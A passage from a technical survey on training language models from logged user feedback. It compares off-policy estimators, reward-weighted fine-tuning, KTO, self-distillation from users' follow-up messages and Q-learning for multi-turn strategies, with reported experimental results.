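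Another problem is that rewards usually run from 0 to 1, so a reply with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the sum. The worst replies then have no effect on training, which raises the probability of all the others. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Subtracting the three users' average of 0.67 changes their rewards to 0.33, 0.23 and −0.57, so training now lowers the probability of the third reply. With random logging and unlimited data, a constant baseline would not change which policy is best, but it matters in practice because real logs are small and often not random.

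When training makes a bad reply less likely, the probability has to go somewhere else, and so far nothing steers it toward better replies. It could go to even worse ones. The doubly robust objective adds a reward model $\hat r$, trained on the log, which can score replies that nobody has tried:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i, y) \;+\; w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i, y_i)\big)\right]$$

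The first part is the reward model's prediction for the new policy. The second part uses the logged cases to correct its errors. Suppose the support desk's reward model predicts that B solves 80% of problems, when it actually solves 60%. The model therefore predicts a 70% success rate for the new policy. The logged cases with B fall short of the prediction by 20 points on average. They make up a tenth of the log and have a weight of 8, so the correction is $0.1 \times 8 \times (-0.2)$, or −16 points, and the estimate is again 54%.

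A "doubly robust" estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is right. A program can't sum over every possible reply, so it samples some from the new model. Xu and colleagues extend the idea to preference pairs, but still clip the weights and add a KL penalty to keep training stable. If the logging policy always showed its top reply, the weights can't be right, so the result depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

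### Tests on translation and map questions

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these repairs on machine translation. They took systems trained on other kinds of text, had them translate TED talks and news articles, and logged the top translation of each sentence. The reward was the translation's BLEU score against a reference translation that the learning program never saw. The table shows the improvement in BLEU on new sentences.

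| | TED talks, German to English | News, French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalization | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Self-normalization and a reward model | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| The same, with the reward model's influence tuned | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Training on the reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The best method achieved over two thirds of the possible gain on TED talks and 40% on news. The reward model scored single sentences poorly, with an average error of 15 BLEU points on TED talks, but its errors largely canceled out over the whole log.

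Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the experiment with randomly sampled translations, as the theory requires. The best result on TED talks was +2.09, barely above the earlier +2.02, so they conclude that logging only the top translation is acceptable. That may hold for translation, where sentences share many words and phrases, but replies to open-ended questions have much less in common. The feedback was also simulated and far more reliable than eBay's star ratings.

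Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, collected human feedback on a system that turned questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Few people can read these queries, so the researchers converted each one into simple statements, such as which town it searched, and asked people to mark each statement right or wrong. Nine people judged 995 queries, averaging 16 seconds per query. The researchers also built a larger log of 22,765 queries and simulated the feedback by comparing each query with the correct one.

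| Training method | F1 score, human feedback | F1 score, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Reward times probability, without repairs | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| With self-normalization | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Feedback on each token | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Feedback on each token and self-normalization | 58.44 | 64.41 |

F1 combines the share of the system's answers that were correct with the share of all questions it answered correctly. Self-normalization normally requires the probability of every reply in the log, and recomputing these probabilities at each training step is too slow for a neural network. The researchers instead used slightly outdated probabilities and refreshed them four times in each pass through the data.

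With the larger log, imitating the correct queries alone brought 5.8 of the 7 points gained. Using the rewards without repairs did worse than imitation. The most useful addition was feedback on each token, which let the system learn from queries that were only partly wrong, but ordinary users rarely give feedback this precise. About 90% of the corrections from human feedback involved a wrong label, such as searching for retail land when someone asked for a florist.

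The token-level method used the log of the model's probabilities, with a reward of 1 for tokens people approved and 0 for the others. Apart from the self-normalization, this is maximum likelihood training on the approved tokens.

### Likelihood with weights

The same approach works for whole replies. Reward-weighted fine-tuning maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \mu}\left[ r(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

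which is the ordinary likelihood objective with each reply multiplied by its reward. Developers can use their existing fine-tuning software, and they need neither propensities nor their enormous ratios.

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, explain why this should work. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Taking $u$ to be the importance weight, and assuming that rewards are never negative,

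$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\, r\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\!\left[r\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r \log \pi] + C$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the new policy. So raising the weighted likelihood raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward.

The guarantee is exact only when the new policy equals the logging policy, and it weakens quickly as they move apart. For the support desk's policy that gives B 80% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is 5%, but the true figure is 54%. The policy that maximizes the weighted likelihood gives each reply in proportion to $\mu(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, so it gives B 18% of the time. The desk would get the same policy by imitating only its solved cases, because a reward of 1 or 0 either keeps a transcript or discards it. If the company releases that policy,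 collects a new log and trains again, the odds of B double each time, so B reaches 78% after five rounds, counting the first.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards makes training push directly toward B. Success at the support desk averages 33%, so with that average as the baseline, A's 900 cases have a total adjusted reward of $900 \times (0.30 - 0.33)$, or −27, and B's 100 cases have +27. But the log-probability of A can fall without limit, so the objective has no maximum, and the developer has to add a penalty or decide when to stop training.

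Mukherjee and colleagues tested both versions on short conversations in which a small language model answered questions. The simulated user followed a script, asking for an answer, then for deeper thought, then for a final answer, and GPT-4o scored each conversation. The baseline was the average score over three attempts at the same question, but a log of real users would rarely contain repeated attempts. They ran 12 experiments on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. The version with the baseline was the most accurate in seven, although it was clearly better than the plain version in only three.

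On a set of science questions, training raised accuracy with written reasoning from 38% to 80%, compared with 70% for imitating the highest-scoring conversations. Some of this gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained model scored 0% on one dataset of math problems. The training reward was a score from GPT-4o, yet on three of the six datasets with written reasoning, the trained model received lower scores than the untrained one. The accuracy gains are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the method reliably raises the reward.

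Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, combine weighted likelihood with importance weights. Their method, A-LoL, treats the whole reply as a single action and follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(x,y) - V_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\; \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

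Here $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's expected reward in context $x$, so the first factor, called the advantage, is positive when the logged reply earned more than that. The number $\epsilon$ limits how far the importance weight can move from 1. Setting both the advantage and the weight to 1 gives maximum likelihood training. A-LoL also discards every reply with a negative advantage, which avoids pushing log-probabilities down without limit but means the model never learns directly what to avoid.

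The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 143,000 conversations with an assistant, with scores from a reward model. The starting model averaged 44.7. Maximum likelihood training on the replies raters preferred raised this to 51.9, weighting by reward raised it to 54.8, and A-LoL reached 57.3 after discarding about a third of those replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training on preference pairs, scored slightly higher at 58.6, but its replies were more than 50% longer.

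A-LoL can also make use of poor logs. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on upvoted Reddit replies and another on downvoted ones. The second model earned almost the same reward as the first, 3.14 against 3.15, because A-LoL discarded about half of its training data and learned from useful examples in the rest. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety, so the result shows only that unpopular replies often score well on those measures.

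### Yes-or-no feedback

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for feedback as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO measures how much more likely the new model is to give a reply than the reference model:

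$$s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It then assigns each logged reply a value, which *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply was desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - s_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it was undesirable} \end{cases}$$

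Training maximizes the average value. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the new model and the reference model, which is the average of $s_\theta$ over the new model's own replies. KTO therefore raises the probability of approved replies and lowers that of disapproved ones, relative to how much the model has changed overall. The curve flattens at both ends, so once a reply's probability has changed enough, training on that reply has little further effect. Bad replies therefore don't cause the runaway effect that a baseline can produce in weighted likelihood.

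The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ act much like a baseline. If users approve of a reply with probability $p$, the initial push on its log-probability is proportional to $\lambda_D\, p - \lambda_U (1-p)$. With equal constants, KTO encourages replies that more than half of users approve of. This suits the support desk, where A succeeds 30% of the time and B 60%. But if A succeeded 60% of the time and B 90%, and staff still gave A in nine cases out of ten, KTO would encourage both. With a small $\beta$, the trained model would end up giving B about 31% of the time, because the log contains so many approvals of A. Making $\lambda_U$ three times $\lambda_D$ raises the threshold to 75%, so training moves toward B.

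Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, discarding the comparison between them. KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which is useful because user feedback is often unbalanced. An even simpler method, with rewards of +1 and −1 and clipped importance weights, did as well as DPO on models up to 13 billion parameters but much worse at 30 billion.

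Most of these labels came from people comparing replies for a dataset. In real use, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the few users who click, and KTO cannot correct for who those users are or which replies the old model tended to give. Training on a thumbs-down also lowers the probability of one reply without showing what the user wanted instead.

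## Can a user's next message teach the model directly?

A user's next message often identifies a mistake and how to fix it, which a thumbs-down doesn't. For example, if a user writes "I said YES or NO only", a capable model will usually correct its answer at once. But the correction doesn't last beyond the conversation, because the model's weights don't change. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make such corrections permanent without asking anyone for a rating.

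### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model as its own teacher. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains. Training then has four steps:

1. The program takes the request $x$, the reply $y$ and the user's follow-up $o$ from the conversation.
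2. It adds the follow-up to the request, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
3. It runs the original reply through the model with and without this addition, and records the probability of each token both times. The model doesn't write a new reply.
4. It raises the probability of the tokens that the follow-up made more likely, and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

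Let $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ be the probability of the token at position $i$ without the follow-up, and let $q_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$ be its probability in hindsight, with the follow-up added. The signal for that token is the log-ratio of the two:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With invented probabilities, the example might look like this:

| Token | Probability at first | Probability in hindsight | Log-ratio |
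|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.47 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The comma gets most of the blame because the reply should have ended after "YES." The words "is wet" get almost none because each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, and "is wet" is a sensible way to continue "YES, water." Training on a thumbs-down would have lowered the probability of the whole reply, including the correct "YES."

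The log-ratio takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, on average, this has the same effect as minimizing

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\right)$$

where the bar means that training treats the hindsight version as a fixed target. Training one model to match another's probabilities is known as distillation, so this is self-distillation. The hindsight version gives a probability to every possible token, so it also determines where the probability taken from a bad token should go. Here it should go to ending the reply after YES.

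There is also a theoretical argument that the method serves the user's wishes. It assumes that people choose messages that are rewarding to them, and that the model responds to a follow-up as a Bayesian would:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o) = \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The fraction measures how much likelier the follow-up is after reply $y$ than on average. Under these assumptions, the average log-ratio of a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalizing term. Kleine Buening and colleagues call these assumptions idealized, and they fit complaints badly. A user is far likelier to write "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy reply than after a plain YES. A strict Bayesian would therefore infer from the complaint that the reply was wordy and make wordy replies more probable. The method has the opposite effect because its prompt presents the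 follow-up as guidance for a better answer. Its success therefore depends on how well the model understands the message, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

The content of the feedback matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the hindsight version either a correct solution or a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt. Using the critique led to scores 5.3 points higher than using the solution, and 16.1 points higher than reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. A correct solution usually differs from the attempt in wording and approach, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right. Users' complaints have the advantage of addressing the model's own reply, though few users go through it step by step.

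### Tests on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 of these conversations had no follow-up, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Math and coding | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
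|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (fine-tuned) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (with DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval measures how often an automated judge picks the model's answer over a reference answer, IFEval checks whether the model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The math and creative writing scores come from ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests.

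Most of the gains are modest. The one clear loss is on math and coding, where Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suspect that smaller models are worse at interpreting follow-up messages. Yet Qwen3-4B also made the largest gain in the table, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, so it did learn from the messages, though apparently not how to solve harder problems.

Training Qwen3-8B on a random WildChat sample with the same number of conversations still raised its AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points, but lowered its math and coding score by 0.6. The damage was small partly because unrelated messages have little effect. If a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27×4?", the log-ratios for the email are close to zero. They are sometimes slightly positive, so the method can treat a change of subject as mild approval.

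The method can also adapt a model to one person. After Qwen3-4B had only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge instructed to consider style and ignore factual accuracy preferred it to its original version in 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A user could also steer the model toward harmful behavior in the same way, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish between well-meant and hostile feedback.

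### Replies that another model wrote

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in WildChat, so all of this data was off-policy. The training program scored each token in a context that another model had created. If Qwen often opens with an apology and GPT-4 doesn't, the log contains no complaints about Qwen's apologies, and Qwen isn't trained to correct them. Importance weights could reduce this bias in principle, but they require the probabilities the GPT models assigned to their own tokens, which the log doesn't include. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried estimating these probabilities by fine-tuning a model on the replies, found no meaningful difference in early tests, and did not correct the bias.

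Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, work out how large the bias can be. Let $g_{\text{log}}$ be the gradient computed on logged replies and $g_{\text{on}}$ the gradient computed on the model's own. If no single context contributes a gradient larger than $G$, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{log}} - g_{\text{on}} \rVert \;\le\; 2G\, D_{\text{TV}}(\nu_{\text{log}}, \nu_\theta)$$

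where $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the partial replies in the log differ from those the model would write, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Two models rarely write the same long reply word for word, so this distance can be close to 1, and the bound then guarantees very little.

When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the GPT models' logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those models. Some of the replies came from a weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

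### Rewrites and personal histories

Meta's researchers instead convert follow-ups into preference pairs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes two methods of reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first, a language model finds messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback. These make up about 27% of all user messages in WildChat. The model in training then uses the feedback to revise its reply, and DPO teaches it to prefer the revision to the original.

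The second method covers requests that got no feedback. A language model summarizes each user's past conversations into a short description of what that person likes, such as statistics and concrete evidence. The model being trained writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using this description. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form the preference pair.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with both methods and tested it on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. An automated judge compared its replies with ChatGPT's original replies, taking each user's history into account.

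| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New replies written without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Revisions guided by the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Ten human participants preferred the models trained with the two methods to the original in 73% and 74% of comparisons. But most of the improvement also appeared in the control experiments. On the WildChat test, the follow-ups added 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained, and the histories added 3.4 of 18.8. Neither made much difference on AlpacaEval, which is unsurprising because that test doesn't measure how well a response suits a particular user.

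The first method also relied heavily on a reward model to discard bad revisions. It gained about 23 points on the WildChat test with this filter but only 2.5 without it. So the follow-ups supplied ideas for better replies, but the reward model was needed to determine which revisions were better.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. This brings the data closer to on-policy, but the users' complaints now follow replies they weren't written about. A user who wrote "make it shorter" was reacting to ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's may already have been short.

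Meta also tested feedback on reasoning. Simulated users pointed to the wrong step in a math solution without explaining how to fix it, and Llama learned from its own revisions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Here the feedback was always accurate because it came from human labels of each step.

A reward model can be trained on users' replies. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on real follow-ups without annotated preference pairs, matched or outperformed conventional ones, including some with 70 billion parameters. They did especially well on tests of correctness. The paper's explanation is that users tend to complain about long, wrong answers, which other reward models may overrate.

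### Choosing which messages to learn from

A message that surprises the model may contain something new and valuable, or it may be noise. Wang, Su and colleagues argue in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) that a model can't tell which by itself. Their method, UNO, therefore treats surprising feedback more cautiously.

UNO first has the model condense each user's feedback into rules. For example, if a user complains that a news report about a research paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and explain the practical impact. The model then revises its reply to follow the rules, and the original and revised replies form a preference pair. UNO also groups similar conversations and asks the model to guess the rules from each request alone. The average distance between the guessed and actual rules is the group's "cognitive gap."

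When the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the preference pairs. It keeps the adapter only if an automated judge prefers the new replies more than 53% of the time. When the gap is large or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The original model writes a draft, the critic predicts what a user would object to, and the original model revises the draft.

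The argument for this uses Bayes' theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the share of feedback that is good, and let $R$ be how many times likelier good feedback is than noise to have a small gap. The share of noise among small-gap feedback is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,R}$$

If half of all feedback is good and $R$ is 9, only 10% of the small-gap feedback is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that large-gap feedback contains good feedback and noise in about their overall proportions, so half of it would still be noise. The drawback of this caution is that UNO changes the model's default replies mainly where the model could nearly have predicted the complaint.

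On MemoryBench, where a simulated user comments on each model's own replies, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's average score over four kinds of task from 64.3 to 66.9. Ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs lowered it to 63.0. The gap was larger for phi-4, which rose from 60.6 to 63.6 with UNO and fell to 56.0 with DPO. UNO also did better than the alternatives on real conversations, but its extra drafts and revisions make replies take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

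Li and colleagues divide up the message itself, since one message can contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request. Their method, selective self-learning, sorts each part by asking whether every fully valid reply to the original request would have to satisfy it:

- **Fix** means yes, as with a factual correction.
- **Spec** means that the part is compatible with the request but optional, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.
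- **Null** covers unclear comments, contradictions and unrelated requests.

In the real conversations, only 19% of the parts were Fixes, while 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. One adapter learns from the Fixes through self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. A second adapter uses the Specs to learn when to leave a reply alone and when to suggest an improvement. The Nulls are not used for training.

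Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 real interactions and compared several versions. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the new reply to the logged one.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Preferred to logged reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4% |
| Self-distillation from whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7% |
| One adapter for Fixes and Specs | 82.9 | 44.6 | 62.2 | 77.8% |
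| Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 77.5% |
| Full method | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 | 78.8% |

Self-distillation from whole messages, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, made both the model and a second one, Ministral3-14B, worse on all four measures. This conflicts with the earlier gains, and the cause is unclear. Li and colleagues used a different sample of conversations, trained only an adapter, and may have tuned the method less carefully than their own. The comparison among their own versions is more informative. Adding the Specs to the Fixes in one adapter removed nearly all of the gains on IFEval and AlpacaEval, which suggests that a model shouldn't learn to apply one user's requirement, such as making a pasta recipe vegan, to everyone's requests.

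Another option is to adapt the model to each user separately. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the model's weights. It records how the model's internal activity changes between the first reply and the reply after feedback, averages these changes over a user's conversations, and adds the average to the model's internal activity when it answers that user's next request. In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, from 1,364 to 1,605. By the standard formula, that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unmodified model.

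Results from simulated users deserve some caution because simulated feedback may be more usable than real feedback. MemoryBench's designers found that human annotators couldn't distinguish its simulated logs from real ones. But when Li and colleagues used a language model to assess whether feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on, it classified 97% of first feedback opportunities in the simulated logs as fully usable, compared with 50% in the real ones. The gap remained when they compared similar tasks (97% and 54%).

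### A year of nightly updates

Most of these experiments train a model once or twice. A company that learns continuously from its users would repeat the process many times, and each new model would produce the next day's data. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran the longest test of this so far, with 127 simulated deployments lasting up to a year.

The models were small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose the attempts good enough to learn from, and overnight the program trained an adapter to imitate them. In most of the experiments, the task was to find and buy a product in WebShop, a simulated online store. Kongsilp measured progress on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

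The first experiment compared judges over 14 days:

| Judge | What it used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction, always read correctly | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| No learning | None | 14 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly at first, then lost most of their gains. In a separate run, five models that used the user's words to help judge themselves trained for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes ended the year at 61.

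Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a small model that read the user's request and reaction and stayed fixed during each deployment. The judge did reasonably well with users who reacted plainly. The next experiment used an improved version of the judge and more realistic users, who were sometimes vague or polite about failure. Three of the five deployments collapsed to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night.

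In one of them, a shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this its highest score, so that night's training reinforced buying nothing. All five bad lessons that the collapsed models learned on the first night came from polite give-ups like this one.

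A third version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five new deployments scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night.

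Across 97 of the two-week shopping deployments, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Kongsilp notes that the relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the deployments that used true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

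The first night provides better evidence because all the models started from about the same level. Seven of the 20 deployments with a separate judge learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

But keeping failures out of the lessons wasn't enough to prevent a decline. The four successful deployments with the third judge fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. This judge was cautious and accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier models kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. To test this explanation, Kongsilp proposes limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two lessons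 a day.

### Thanks for a failure nobody noticed

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer sees only the conversation, not the database that records the result. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The model didn't finish the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The judge correctly recognized that the customer was satisfied, so it accepted the failed attempt as an example for the model to learn from.

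Of the conversations the judge accepted, 80% were failures that customers had thanked the model for. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter models completed fell from 23% to 4%. Reading customers' emotions more accurately would not have helped, because their reactions contained no information about whether the task had succeeded.

Models that learned only from true successes also got worse overall, falling from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. Their score on those tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but their score on telecom tasks, which they never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each condition had only three deployments and the tests were small.

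Kongsilp's findings may not carry over to larger models, which may judge themselves better and be less easily harmed by one bad lesson. The shopping task is also unusually easy to learn and unlearn. The models bought something in 19% of tasks before training and 99% after learning from true outcomes, but the quality of their purchases didn't improve. They had mainly learned to press the "buy" button, and a few examples of leaving without buying could undo that. The comparison between judges isn't quite fair, because with every judge except the true outcome, the models also got a second attempt at failed purchases and were trained on the difference.

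All the users were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shoppers and gave the third judge additional training examples after seeing how the second had failed. Real customers may be less polite than these shoppers, or may notice more. The model was trained to imitate accepted attempts, with some preference training, so the collapses don't show what self-distillation would do with the same messages. But self-distillation has a related weakness, because a thank-you from a user who missed an error gives the hindsight version no evidence that the reply should change.

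Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do as well as what they write. Customers who return a product or cancel a booking aren't softening their feedback to be polite, and these actions can reveal a mistake they missed at the time. But the actions may come only days and many replies later.

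## How can a strategy over many turns be learned from old conversations?

When a customer returns a product days after a chat, the training program must work out which of many replies was at fault. Reinforcement learning handles this by estimating values, which predict how well a conversation will end from a given point. NJFun's designers could estimate these values reliably because their phone service had few options. A language model chooses among vastly more replies, most of which do not appear in the logs, so its value estimates can be badly wrong.

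### A question that pays off later

Suppose a printer fault has two equally likely causes, each with its own fix. An assistant that guesses solves 50% of cases. If it first asks which light is blinking, it can pick the right fix and solve 90%. The question alone doesn't fix the printer, so a method that scores each reply by its immediate result will never teach the assistant to ask. But some customers leave when they get a question instead of an answer. If 20% of them leave, asking solves 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of cases. Guessing is better only if more than 44% leave.

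As before, the state $s$ is the conversation so far and the action $a$ is the next reply. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after giving reply $a$ and then following policy $\pi$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the replies the policy might give. The two are linked:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, V^\pi(s')\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

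Here $s'$ is the conversation after the user responds. If future rewards are not discounted and a fifth of customers leave, the question has a value of 0.72 and the guess has a value of 0.5, even though the question has an immediate reward of zero.

Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy, even if the log comes from a worse one. For each logged step, it adjusts the network's estimate toward a target made of the reward plus the highest value available at the next step:

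$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2\right]$$

The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. When a case is solved, training first changes the value of the last reply, then of the one before it, and so on back to the start of the conversation.

### Two IT experts

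Levine's friendly support agent, who calms angry customers but gets hard technical questions wrong, shows what this makes possible. Suppose a second IT expert knows the answers but has less charm, and the log contains these cases, all with a hard technical problem:

| Customer at the start | Expert | Cases | Calmed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Friendly | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Angry | Technical | 100 | 0 | 10 |
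| Calm | Technical | 100 | already calm | 70 |

Q-learning can combine parts of two experts' conversations into a strategy that neither expert used, which researchers call stitching. It assigns a value of 0.7 to a calm customer with a hard problem, because the technical expert has a 70% chance of solving the problem from there. The friendly opening leads to that state 80% of the time, so its value with an angry customer is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The learned strategy is therefore to calm the customer and then give the technical fix. A simpler improvement on plain imitation is to copy whichever expert did best in each situation, but for angry customers that is the technical expert, who solved only 10% of cases.

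The 56% depends on the assumption that a customer who has just calmed down behaves like one who was calm from the start, which cannot be confirmed from the log. If customers who have just calmed down still lose patience sooner, the true figure is lower. Stitching is risky whenever two transcripts look alike but the customers' moods differ.

### Why Q-learning overrates untried replies

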